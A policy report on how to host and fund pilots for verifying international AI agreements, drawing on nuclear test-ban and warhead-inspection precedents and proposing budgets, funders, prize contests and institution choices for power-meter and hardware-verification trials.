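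The UAE could offer by far the largest site, and a pilot in Abu Dhabi could test whether power meters work at large scale. But the site would be little more neutral than one in the United States, because G42, the Emirati AI company, removed Chinese equipment from its operations to satisfy Washington and needs American licences for each large delivery of chips.

Kazakhstan may be a suitable host. According to 蕃新聞, it was the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO in September. It gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union and now hosts an international reserve of reactor fuel for the IAEA. Its national supercomputer, which opened in 2025, uses NVIDIA H200 chips, the same type as in Amodo's pilot. But Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and has few specialists in AI hardware, so limiting its role to a small joint test would be sensible.

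### Sweden and the Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden's work on nuclear testing is the best precedent for a small country that wants to prepare a verification system before the great powers agree to use it. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which studied how countries could share seismic data to detect underground explosions. The group's mandate did not allow it to judge whether the system would be good enough for a treaty, so American and Soviet scientists could discuss stations and data formats while their governments argued about whether to ban tests at all.

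Sweden could offer expertise as well as neutrality. Its defence research institute had run a seismic observatory since the late 1960s, and one of the institute's scientists, Ola Dahlman, chaired the group from 1982 to 1996. The group held three large trials:

- From October to December 1984, 37 countries exchanged short numerical descriptions of seismic signals from 75 stations, using the communications network of the world's weather services. Some messages arrived late or not at all, and the southern hemisphere had too few good stations.
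- The main part of the second trial ran for six weeks from April 1991, with 34 countries and 60 stations. Participants now exchanged recordings of the signals too. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the data in parallel. The system required too much manual work, and the centres had to reconcile their different results.
- The third trial began full operation in January 1995, and about 60 countries eventually took part. The best stations sent data continuously to a single centre. Its computers listed many events that were false or in the wrong place, so human analysts had to review the lists.

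The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its negotiators adopted much of the third trial's design, including a main network of 50 seismic stations and a larger one in reserve. They could do this quickly because the experts had kept working through years when a treaty looked unlikely. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring system operates and has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced.

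The group's experience suggests two changes to current AI pilots. Funders should budget for a second and third version from the start, because none of the early trials produced a system that worked well enough to keep unchanged. The pilots should also be linked in a network, since some faults appeared only when many countries took part. Two institutes might, for example, interpret the same power data differently, and neither would notice the problem alone.

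The 1995 trial's single data centre was in Arlington, Virginia, a few kilometres from the Pentagon. Other countries accepted this location for a trial because they all received the data and could check the analysis themselves. The work moved to Vienna after the treaty was signed. A host's nationality may therefore matter less in an early AI pilot if every participant gets the raw readings.

Seismologists can study a rival country's nuclear test without visiting the site, because an explosion sends waves through the planet. AI verifiers can't do the same with a data centre, because its power readings come from inside the fence and the operator may regard them as secret. Open sharing is realistic for public models on a Swiss or Singaporean cluster, but it will be much harder for a company's unreleased model.

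### How Norway inspected without learning secrets

Norway and Britain faced a stricter version of this problem. In 2007 they began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that a nuclear-armed country had dismantled a warhead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping other countries make nuclear weapons and forbids Norway from seeking such help, so even an accidental leak could have put both in breach.

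They dealt with this in several ways:

1. They exchanged roles. In the first full exercise, in Norway in 2009, Norwegians played an imaginary nuclear power and British experts played inspectors from a country without such weapons. The site and the "weapon" therefore contained no real warhead secrets.
2. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. The inspectors could practise sealing containers and following them through a building, but their detectors had nothing secret to measure.
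3. They designed an information barrier together, starting from unclassified ideas. Norway could examine the whole device because it did not contain British weapons data.
4. They controlled access. In 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site under rules that limited where they could go, what they could carry and what they could see.

The exchange of roles is the most useful part for AI verification. A neutral country could play the AI power and train a public model on its own cluster, while American and Chinese engineers acted as inspectors. Both teams would learn where the equipment fails and how much access they need, without either country having to open one of its own data centres. The exercise would let both governments try out the rules before anything was at stake, though it could not show that a real American or Chinese operator would cooperate.

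Inspectors in the exercises could follow a sealed container between rooms, but this did not prove that the container held a real warhead at the start. Similarly, a perfect record of a cluster's activity during a pilot would provide little evidence of what the chips did before the meters were installed.

Sweden and the United States later joined the two countries in a partnership that held an exercise at a British air base in 2017. Their work is good evidence that countries can protect secrets during an inspection, but because all four were friendly to one another, it is much weaker evidence that rivals would believe the result.

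A neutral host could also help rivals decide who builds the measuring equipment. Suppose a manufacturer delivers ten identical power meters. The host stores them and draws one at random for installation, and the two sides take the other nine apart. If the manufacturer has rigged one meter, the host has a one-in-ten chance of installing it. Otherwise, the two sides will examine it, and a good examination should find the fault. If two or more are rigged, the two sides are certain to examine at least one of them. The host needs a storeroom and both sides' trust that it will run a fair draw, but little technical skill. This method will not catch a weakness that all ten meters share and nobody knows how to find.

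### A civilian research centre in Germany

In 2019 and 2022, France and Germany ran exercises on dismantling a nuclear warhead at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large public research centre in western Germany. Experts from about a dozen countries played the hosts and inspectors, using a harmless substitute for the warhead. They practised checking the rooms, applying seals and using radiation detectors to confirm that nobody had removed nuclear material.

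Jülich had worked on civilian nuclear energy for decades, so it already had suitable halls, radiation experts and guards. Because it does not build weapons, foreign visitors did not have to pass through a secret site, and the organisers could discuss the results openly. A weapons laboratory would have offered more realistic conditions but less openness.

The Jülich research centre has hosted disarmament exercises and now operates JUPITER, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, with about 24,000 NVIDIA chips. Few other places have that experience and an AI cluster of this size, so Jülich would be an excellent site for a pilot among European countries and their allies. China would not see Germany as neutral, because it belongs to NATO and Pax Silica. But Chinese engineers might find a civilian centre in Germany easier to visit than an American laboratory, and the two governments could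 agree on the terms for one named building.

### What international agencies could contribute

A pilot can borrow the IAEA's methods without creating an agency with inspectors and legal powers, which is what people who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess countries' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI counterpart to each. Krawec rated them for technical difficulty, the institutions they would need, political support and the time they would take.

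According to Krawec, the agency's main strength is that it compares information from different sources. A country declares what it has, inspectors collect their own data, and analysts add news reports, scientific papers and other public material. Software gathers the public material and updates the collection twice a day, and analysts then remove errors. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI, because they would not need permission from a company or government. A pilot could use it to check, for instance, whether an operator had announced a chip delivery that was missing from its declaration.

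Krawec is less hopeful about hardware inventories, in which operators would report all the chips, servers and networking equipment in a data centre. The IAEA can require such lists for nuclear material, but no AI agency has that power. This is a smaller obstacle in a pilot, because the operator has volunteered and can agree in a contract to report its equipment.

The accounting is simple. If a site starts the month with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and sends away 300, it should finish with 10,200. If the verifier counts only 10,150, the operator has to explain where the other 50 went. Plutonium is harder to account for, because some sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Chips can be counted one by one, but the verifier still needs meters or logs to know how they are being used.

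The IAEA could advise on all of this, but running AI inspections would require a new mandate. Its statute covers atomic energy, and its inspectors enter sites under agreements about nuclear material. Amending the statute requires approval by two-thirds of the countries voting, then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's governing board, but more than 25 years later, too few had accepted it for it to take effect. An amendment giving the agency access to the world's most valuable data centres would probably be at least as controversial.

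Other bodies have similar gaps. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in Geneva, sets technical standards but has no inspectors. The UN's new scientific panel on AI and its annual dialogue on AI governance cover only non-military uses. According to Xinhua, WAICO aims to promote cooperation and make AI safe and fair, but the reported agreement does not mention inspections. The US government would also distrust a host in Shanghai as much as the Chinese government distrusts one in Virginia.

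The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, is the most direct UN discussion of the subject. It gives the views of independent scientists and does not commit the UN. One option it describes is a neutral data centre, much like the one Harack proposes, that the parties would build and guard together. Unlike renting part of Alps, this would let each side watch the building from the first day of construction.

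The board also explains that a neutral host may not be enough, because the parties may be unable to identify a third party they all trust. It finds verification hardware especially attractive in that case. But experts disagree widely on whether such hardware could work between rival states. Optimists think it could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. A pilot is a cheap way to narrow that disagreement, at least for simpler devices such as power meters.

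The brief also proposes a role for an international body that would not require inspectors at first. Developers would notify their government or a designated body before a very large training run, and cloud operators would check for this notice before providing the chips. A neutral country could test the procedure on its own supercomputer by having the operator refuse any large job without a notice. The red team would then try to split a training run into jobs small enough to escape the rule. The board warns that developers could also rent computers in a country outside the system, which a test at one site would not reveal.

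### Skills, licences and trust

The board's brief does not say who would staff a neutral data centre, and most small countries have very few people who could attack an AI chip or judge such an attack. This is less of a problem for operating the site, since the engineers in Lugano already run more than 10,000 chips and know what normal power use looks like. The host can bring in outsiders for the red team.

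The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international agency in The Hague, avoids relying on any one country to analyse its samples. It sends them to laboratories around the world, including some in the United States and China, and at least two analyse each sample. Laboratories must pass regular tests to remain eligible. An AI agency could test red teams in the same way, by giving each one a server with known flaws and counting how many the team finds. The results would also provide an estimate of how often an unsound system might pass.

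American export controls could prevent a pilot in a neutral country from sharing chip information with Chinese engineers or using Chinese hardware. The rules still apply to advanced chips after they leave the United States, so a Chinese engineer in Switzerland may need American permission to read unpublished technical information about them, even if the Swiss government has no objection. Adding Chinese hardware to avoid this problem could bring the host up against another American rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei AI chips, including outside China, could violate its export controls.

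The organisers should ask the US government for one written authorisation covering the named site, people and equipment before they choose the country. If it refuses, the pilot can still use power meters and public information about the chips. A refusal would also give the funder useful evidence of how seriously the US government takes joint verification.

Great powers sometimes accept outside inspectors, so the hardest objection to neutral or international hosts, that great powers trust only their own inspectors, is too strong as a general rule. Both the United States and China let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian nuclear facilities, and OPCW inspectors watched the United States destroy its chemical weapons. But for their most important missile treaties, the United States and Russia insisted on using their own inspectors instead of an international agency's. Great powers seem to accept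 outside inspectors where the secrets are less sensitive, or where many countries have the same obligations.

The host does not have to provide the inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna collects and analyses data about possible nuclear tests, but governments decide whether an event was a violation. The United States also runs its own detection network, so it can check the organisation's data against its own. A neutral AI host could similarly guard the site, store the equipment and publish the readings, while American and Chinese engineers used their own instruments and reached their own conclusions. Each government would then have to trust the host to keep the other side from interfering, but would not have to rely on its technical judgement.

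### The Geneva summit in June 2027

Switzerland could offer something like this when it hosts the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government set the summit's broad direction in August 2026. It chose Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the event, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

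Swiss officials have not publicly stressed verification as a priority. At a UN meeting in July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that the Geneva summit should help all countries, including developing ones, take part in AI, and should connect rules more closely with science and practical uses (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). He also wanted AI governance to become operational. A verification trial would fit that aim, but whether verification becomes a central topic, as Milton hopes, still depends on governments asking for it.

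A full pilot would take too long to finish before the summit, since Lucid has allowed 18 months for sixteen chips. A demonstration is more realistic. The operators of Alps could put power meters on a small section of the machine, run Apertus, and switch between training and inference without telling visiting American and Chinese teams which was which. The teams could bring their own meters and publish their guesses alongside the correct answers. If they could not tell the two apart even when nobody was trying to deceive them, governments would learn early that this method needs more work.

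The summit could also set up an expert group like the one created in 1976, which would run trials and leave treaty decisions to governments. The group would need members from both the United States and China, or it would repeat the work of the existing network of AI institutes. The two governments could agree on this through their own dialogue, and Switzerland could provide a small secretariat. Switzerland should ask them well before June, because a two-day summit leaves little time to negotiate who may open a server.

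## Who should pay, how much and on what conditions

A short demonstration could use an existing machine, such as Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. An 18-month pilot that lets attackers open the servers usually needs its own hardware, and IFP considers access to this hardware a major bottleneck. One current AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rack-scale system, in which a cabinet of chips works as one machine, can cost more than $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for developing verification tools might cost tens of millions.

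A highly secure site would add to this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that would protect AI models from the most capable states, partly with links that carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technologies, and recommends the design for pilot deployments, among other uses. It acknowledges that fixed software and restricted physical access would limit what the site could do. These restrictions would be awkward for an early verification pilot, because its engineers need to change the equipment after each successful attack.

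### A sample budget

The estimate below is for a pilot the size of Lucid's European testbed, with two eight-chip servers and running for 18 months. It does not use Lucid's accounts. It assumes that a server costs $400,000 and a staff member costs $350,000 a year with overheads, the figure IFP uses for CAISI. It also assumes that an attacker costs $500,000 a year, because few people can break into both chips and networks. The attackers' rate is the least certain assumption.

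| Item | Assumption | Cost (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and repairing the equipment | 5 engineers for 18 months | 2,625 |
| Operating the site | 1 engineer for 18 months | 525 |
| Test plan and management | 1 person for 18 months | 525 |
| Judging and publishing | 1 person, half time, for 18 months | 263 |
| Red team | 4 attackers for 6 months | 1,000 |
| Repeating a sample of the attacks | 2 other attackers for 3 months | 250 |
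| AI servers | 2 servers | 800 |
| Meters, taps, checking computers and spares | Lump sum | 400 |
| Space, power and network connection | Lump sum | 150 |
| Lawyers, export licences and travel | Lump sum | 200 |
| Contingency | 15 per cent of the above | 1,011 |
| **Total** | | **7,749** |

Before contingency, people account for 77 per cent of the cost and all the hardware for 18 per cent. A company that donated both servers would reduce the total only from $7.7 million to $6.8 million. Electricity would cost only about $40,000, assuming the two servers together draw 20 kilowatts for 18 months (about 263,000 kilowatt-hours) at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

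Pay makes the biggest difference to the total cost. If everyone except the attackers cost half as much, which might be possible at a British university, the total would be about $5.5 million. An American pilot could cost more than the table suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charity that supports AI safety work, has advertised a software job at $250,000 to $350,000 before overheads, according to the grants database Granted AI.

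Renting chips would save less than a funder might expect. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost about $630,000 over the whole period. The owner would also probably not let a red team take them apart.

The balance between staff and hardware costs depends on the pilot's size. With the same staff, hardware would make up 38 per cent of the cost before contingency if one $3 million rack replaced the two servers, and 85 per cent if a $30 million cluster did. Staff and hardware costs are equal when the computers cost about $4.8 million. Below that, a funder should mainly look for money to pay people. Above it, a hardware loan is more valuable than most grants.

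### What funders have spent so far

Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million, on technical verification research aimed at international coordination. At $1.30 to the pound, the sample pilot would cost about £6 million, more than the low end of that estimate. Milton also says a £10 million project would make Britain a leader in the field. That sum would pay for the sample pilot and leave about £4 million for a second version, which the pilot would probably need, judging by the seismologists' experience.

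Two charitable funding rounds probably account for a good part of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a round on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the investor Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. The round funded one family of devices, in which a secure processor shares a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip and enforces agreed rules.

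The second round came in 2025 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for prototypes, tamper-resistant cases, red teams and workshops. Longview also considered spending $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation dedicated to producing working versions of the secure processor in two to three years.

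In 2026 there was more money for AI safety in general. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI (Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*). According to Granted AI, its grants ran for one to three years in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more. The larger tier could have paid for much of the sample pilot. But the call's stated aims concern model behaviour, so an engineer who wanted to install power meters would have had to argue that the project qualified.

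AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes safety audits of AI companies, has raised $7.5 million, partly from AI companies' employees (The Decoder). This is almost exactly the cost of the sample pilot, though AVERI raised it for a different purpose. Donors who understand the technology are evidently willing to pay for outside checks.

Verification also receives public money, since a government-funded institute hosts Lucid's testbed. In the United States, however, IFP's report recommends that the main research agencies start verification programmes, so the agencies seem to have had none when IFP wrote it.

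### Charities decide quickly, but choose the questions

Longview asked for an initial application of at most 300 words. It aimed to reply within a month, help promising applicants write a full application, and decide within three months of receiving it. Schmidt Sciences kept its call open for three months and planned to answer in the summer. A charity can therefore pay for a pilot's first engineers within about half a year, while a government is still designing a programme.

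Charities influence results mainly by choosing what to fund. Longview named four mechanisms as its top priorities. Three of them, location checks for chips, licences that chips depend on, and limits on how fast data can leave a server, mainly help enforce export controls or prevent model theft. Only the fourth, sensors that measure signals such as power use, directly addresses the inference-only claim.

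Longview accepted applicants from all countries but required their work to apply to leading NVIDIA chips. A Chinese university could seek funding, but not for a project that only worked on Huawei chips. This was a practical choice for a funder that wanted results within one to five years. But if every funder made the same choice, the field would have no tools for the Chinese half of a US-China agreement.

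The organization that judges a pilot should also not need its next grant from a donor that wants governments to slow AI development, such as the Future of Life Institute.

### Research agencies and Project Vela

IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for building complete prototypes and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to pay for the underlying science. The NSF has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme for organisations working on problems that university and company laboratories can't easily solve. The sample pilot would take about 0.5 per cent of that, and IFP says Congress would not need to approve new money. Either agency could also use small-business grants to support a startup before it has a product to sell.

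The agencies would still have to design programmes, invite proposals and sign contracts. They also face a tighter budget. The White House's senior science adviser said in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, although the government had promised $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent for a DARPA programme. The agency, then called ARPA, ran Vela to detect Soviet nuclear tests, starting in 1959, four years before the treaty that IFP connects it with. Vela paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs, and earthquake scientists used the recordings in their own research. A military funder can therefore build up a civilian science and give it instruments that no university could afford.

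The funder also influences which questions get studied. ARPA wanted to tell explosions from earthquakes, and many seismologists worked on that problem because ARPA paid them to. In AI, a Pentagon programme might favour tools for watching a rival's data centres over tools that would let the United States prove its own compliance. It could do this without changing any findings. A funder that wants both kinds of tool should pay for the compliance tools from another source.

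### Money from AI institutes

IFP proposes that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. Both proposals far exceed the $27 million the administration has requested for 2027. At $350,000 each, 184 people would cost about $64 million, leaving $20 million for computing, contractors and grants. That $20 million could pay for two sample pilots in a year, but only if CAISI spent little of it on its many other duties.

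An institute that pays for a pilot can also supply people who understand the models and ask other agencies for help with licences, but its funding is vulnerable to politics. According to The Next Web, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to run CAISI, after four days. The reported reason was Burns's connection to a company that the administration was fighting. An administration could also stop paying for a politically awkward pilot, so the institute should transfer the money before testing starts.

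The British institute, AISI, can also raise money from companies. OpenAI and Microsoft have pledged funds to its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems safe and controllable, according to a government notice that Granted AI reproduces. A similar arrangement could pay for verification. AISI would choose the projects, so a company could not directly reward a red team for going easy on it, but companies could still decline to fund another round if they disliked the results of the first.

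### Money and machines from companies

Companies have commercial reasons to help pay for pilots. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that AI developers want to make believable claims about their models without revealing their methods. A developer might pay for a tool that lets it prove to a hospital which model is handling patients' records. This demand is a better basis for long-term funding than fear of a future treaty, but it favours claims that customers care about, and few customers would pay to learn whether their supplier had secretly trained a new model.

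Two proposals would let companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies that opt in and pay a fee. This resembles the central pool in the Gujarat experiment. But FAS warns that federal agencies now face more partisan influence, and the clearinghouse presumably would too. Because the scheme is optional, a company could also leave after a bad result unless it had agreed to pay for several years.

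Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund with an independent manager. The AI Safety Fund initially worked this way, managed by the nonprofit Meridian Institute. An outside manager reduces the legal risk to competitors who pool their money, since competition authorities may suspect them of colluding. The proposal would require assessors to have red-teaming experience and good security, and would set out approved evaluation methods. A verification pilot should copy these requirements for assessors but leave the methods open, because the red team's job is to find attacks that nobody has listed.

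A company with spare machines can provide hardware faster than cash. IFP suggests that one body collect donated hardware and agree on its specifications, so that research teams don't each have to negotiate with NVIDIA or a cloud operator. Wilkinson reported that companies have already promised AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Credits are less useful than hardware for verification because they buy time on machines in the donor's building, where a red team can't put a probe on the circuit boards.

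The loan agreement should let the red team open the servers and damage some of them, and it should bar the donor from taking them back until the team has repeated its attacks. If the donor could recall the servers at a month's notice, it would have almost as much power as if it could veto the report.

### Prizes for solving a defined problem

A funder can also pay for results. Longview suggested three ways to pay for attacks: hire a dedicated team, run a closed contest that gives vetted experts time and equipment, or run a contest open to anyone. The sample budget pays for a dedicated team, while IFP's two prize designs are closer to the contests.

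IFP's simpler design offers a reward for solving a problem with a clear answer. The organisers don't have to select teams or supply hardware, so they can start quickly. A 2010 act already allows US federal agencies to run prize contests with private money and let a nonprofit administer them, but it bars agencies from giving donors special treatment in return.

One suitable problem for a prize is determining from power use, temperature and similar readings whether a cluster was training a model or running one. IFP reports early evidence that this may be trivial when nobody disguises the work, so the prize should reward programs that also succeed on disguised work. The organisers could record many disguised and undisguised jobs, keep some recordings secret, and score each entry on those.

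The score should penalise false alarms heavily. If a program correctly labels 95 per cent of training jobs and the same share of inference jobs, but only one job in a hundred is training, just 16 per cent of its alarms will be correct. An inspector who acted on every alarm would mostly accuse honest operators.

IFP's other example is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. The method works, but is far too slow for the largest AI models. The industry-funded ZPrize contests paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs of this general kind. Average speed improved 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category, with a gain of up to 150 times in one category. All the entries are public, so anyone can build on them. A verification funder could hope for similar progress, although ZPrize could draw on an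 existing community of cryptographers.

Prizes favour teams that can cover their own costs if they lose. A university group without its own AI server could spend a year on an entry and receive nothing. Paying teams as they reach milestones reduces this problem. The US Department of Energy is offering up to $215 million to companies that reach set stages in building a quantum computer (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). That sum could pay for more than 25 sample pilots. Only US firms can take part, and the same rule in a verification contest would exclude Amodo and every Chinese team.

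### Paying teams to cheat

IFP's more ambitious design is its contest with mock agreements, which would work roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments tell the organisers which agreements they might one day need.
2. Teams from AI institutes, companies and elsewhere submit designs for verification systems. Expert judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best.
3. Each chosen team receives a small cluster and a budget for verification equipment. It runs real AI work on the cluster.
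4. The teams sign a series of mock agreements. They can install any equipment they like on their own clusters, and on another team's if both agree.
5. Some teams try to cheat and the others try to catch them. The organisers pay for undetected violations and for proof of violations.

In the second step's paper review, the judges can find weaknesses that the contest would miss. For instance, a team probably won't blackmail a rival's engineer or plant a backdoor in a chip factory, but the judges can ask whether the system would survive if someone did.

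IFP's sample agreements are progressively harder to check. One allows only inference. Another forbids using models to help make viruses more dangerous, and a third bans a particular model and its close variants. The hardest would allow reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only to make the model safer. IFP accepts that this may be impossible to verify even in principle. Finding out which agreements the tools cannot verify would be one of the contest's most useful results, since diplomats could then avoid them.

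If teams can win prizes only by cheating or catching cheats, everyone has a reason to cheat, and a verifier could do well by accusing every opponent. The organisers could prevent this by secretly drawing lots before each round to decide who must comply, and by paying compliant teams that nobody accuses. The organisers would then learn how often the tools miss violations and how often they raise false alarms.

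They could also fine teams for false accusations. Let *D* be the prize for a correct accusation and *F* the fine for a wrong one. A team that gives a probability *q* to its opponent having cheated gains on average by accusing when

*q* > *F* / (*D* + *F*).

If the fine for a false accusation equals the prize for a correct one, a team should accuse once it is more than 50 per cent sure. If governments would want 90 per cent confidence before making a public accusation, the fine should be nine times the prize. Few teams could afford that in cash, so deducting points would be better.

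A few rounds would not be enough to establish how often verifiers miss violations. If ten teams cheated and the verifiers caught all ten, the true rate of missed violations could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The organisers should therefore pay for many rounds on small clusters before they consider using large clusters.

Cost is also a reason to keep the clusters small. If an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts and cooling adds 40 per cent, a cluster at IFP's one-megawatt limit would hold about 70 servers, which would cost $28 million at the price in the sample budget. Five clusters of that size would cost about $140 million, while five with two servers each would cost $4 million, which a few foundations or one hardware donor could cover.

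IFP says Lucid and others are developing the idea of a prize contest. They know the equipment well, but anyone who intends to compete should not write the scoring rules. Winners should have to explain their methods to the organisers before they are paid. Otherwise, an intelligence agency's team could win a prize and keep the flaw secret for later use. IFP doesn't expect a contest to match what a major power would attempt against a real agreement. As with a university red team, a successful attack would therefore be stronger evidence about the equipment's security than an unsuccessful one.

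### Terms that protect a result

Whoever pays, a few conditions should go into the contract before anyone knows the results:

- **No veto.** Funders see the report when the builder and site operator do, and their objections go through the same process.
- **Fixed money for the whole pilot.** The budget covers repairs and a second round of attacks. Payments depend on completed work, such as a finished set of tests, and never on a pass.
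- **Several funders.** No single funder can end the pilot by leaving, and none pays the red team or judge directly.
- **Full disclosure.** The report lists every donor, amount, loan and condition, and any attempt by a funder to change the tests.

Having several funders protects a pilot better if one of them leaves. Suppose four funders each promise a quarter of the sample budget of $7.7 million and pay in equal instalments. If one leaves halfway through, the pilot loses about $970,000, which an untouched contingency fund would just cover. If a single funder had promised the whole budget and left at the same point, the pilot would lose $3.9 million and almost certainly end. Even better, funders could pay the full amount at the start into an account that an independent trustee controls.

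Four funders with the same interest offer less protection than four with different interests. Three AI companies might all object to the same finding, and two charities may depend on one donor. A good mix for the sample pilot would be a foundation that pays the first engineers, a company that lends the servers, and a government institute and a second foundation that share the other costs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can help build such a mix by promising to match outside donations, for example at two to one, up to a limit, which gives a project a reason to find other supporters.

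A pilot's funding disclosure should name the funders. RAND says it funded its data centre study with income from its operations and gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters. That may be enough detail for a design study, but a foreign official judging a pilot would want to know who the supporters were.

Joint funding from the United States and China would do the most to make the tools acceptable internationally, but would take the longest to arrange. IFP recognises that American involvement could reduce foreign confidence in the tools, and ideally wants other governments to take part or at least see the work. It still prioritises a fast start over international support, which is reasonable for the first power meters and taps, because engineers can redesign them later, but riskier for a chip feature that would take years to replace.

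*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also considers how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. It concludes that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and contact with public authorities and industry. The pilots could follow the same simple rule as the nuclear laboratories' exchange in the 1990s, in which each side paid for its own work and equipment. Two matching pilots on that basis would cost about $15 million at the sample budget's prices, probably less if Chinese salaries are lower, and neither government would have to justify paying the other's engineers.

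## Matching institutions to the purpose of a pilot

Matching pilots in the United States and China might be worth $15 million if the aim is to convince both governments, but not if an engineer only wants to know whether a power meter works. A funder should therefore settle what a pilot is for before approaching any institution. It can then choose institutions in four steps:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, and name the people whose belief has to change. "Show that metering works" is too vague. "Show US negotiators that this cluster ran only inference in March" is specific enough to plan from.
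2. List what the people doing each job will see, and who owns those secrets.
3. Ask every party that has to take part which institutions it would refuse, and for which jobs. Cross those off, however good they are.
4. Fill the jobs one at a time, starting with the job that the fewest institutions can do.

The last step matters because one choice can rule out others. If only two teams could carry out an attack and both use classified methods, the site needs secure rooms. A funder who had already rented space on a university campus could not use either team.

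A party that rejects an institution for one job may still accept it for another. Chinese officials, for example, might refuse to let NVIDIA judge a result but be willing to test its chips. If no candidates remain after the third step, the funder can choose a claim that involves fewer secrets or accept a smaller audience.

### Why refusals come before scores

The table below takes an apparently simpler approach by scoring each kind of host from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and picking the highest average. The scores are judgements rather than measurements. A high score for secrecy means the host's secrecy rules rarely hinder a pilot. The last two columns are weighted averages. One gives 70 per cent of the weight to depth and the other gives 70 per cent to acceptability, with 10 per cent for each remaining criterion.

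| Kind of host | Technical depth | Perceived independence | Secrecy rules | International acceptability | Average, mostly depth | Average, mostly acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Government AI institutes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Chip makers, cloud operators and AI developers | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Universities, nonprofits and small firms | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
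| Neutral states and international bodies | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Companies rank first when depth has the most weight and fourth when acceptability does, while neutral states go from last to first. Universities rank second both times, which makes them a sensible default for a funder who is unsure of the pilot's purpose. But the ranking is sensitive to the exact weights. If depth has half the weight, independence and secrecy a fifth each, and acceptability a tenth, universities lead with 3.6 and companies fall to 3.2.

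A weighted average also assumes that a strength can make up for a weakness. This is reasonable when the weaknesses are moderate, but not when a necessary participant refuses to join. A chip maker's knowledge is no help in a joint trial if China will not attend. Suppose China has a 5 per cent chance of joining a company's trial and a 60 per cent chance of joining a neutral state's. Multiplying these probabilities by the depth-heavy averages gives 0.2 for the company and 1.6 for the neutral state, although the company had the higher average.

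Averaging governments' scores also hides refusals. A host that Washington scores at 5 and Beijing at 1 has the same average as a host that both score at 3, but only the second could hold a joint trial. Scores are more useful for ranking the hosts that remain after every necessary party has had a chance to refuse.

### Three pilots, job by job

The next table applies the procedure to three pilots, with the best alternative in brackets. These are suggestions, and a funder would still have to ask the institutions.

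| Job | Early prototype | Hard attack on a working system | Trial for Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Amodo (University of Bristol) | Oak Ridge (Sandia) | ETH Zurich (matching sites in both countries) |
| Builder | Amodo (Lucid) | Lucid (Amodo) | Each side, from one open design (a Swiss university, for both sides) |
| Attacker | Bristol doctoral students (AISI) | Sandia, with NSA specialists (NCSC) | Redwood Research and Tsinghua University (teams from the two governments) |
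| Judge | AISI (Oxford researchers) | A National Academies panel (RAND) | A panel with equal numbers from each side (members of the UN Scientific Advisory Board) |
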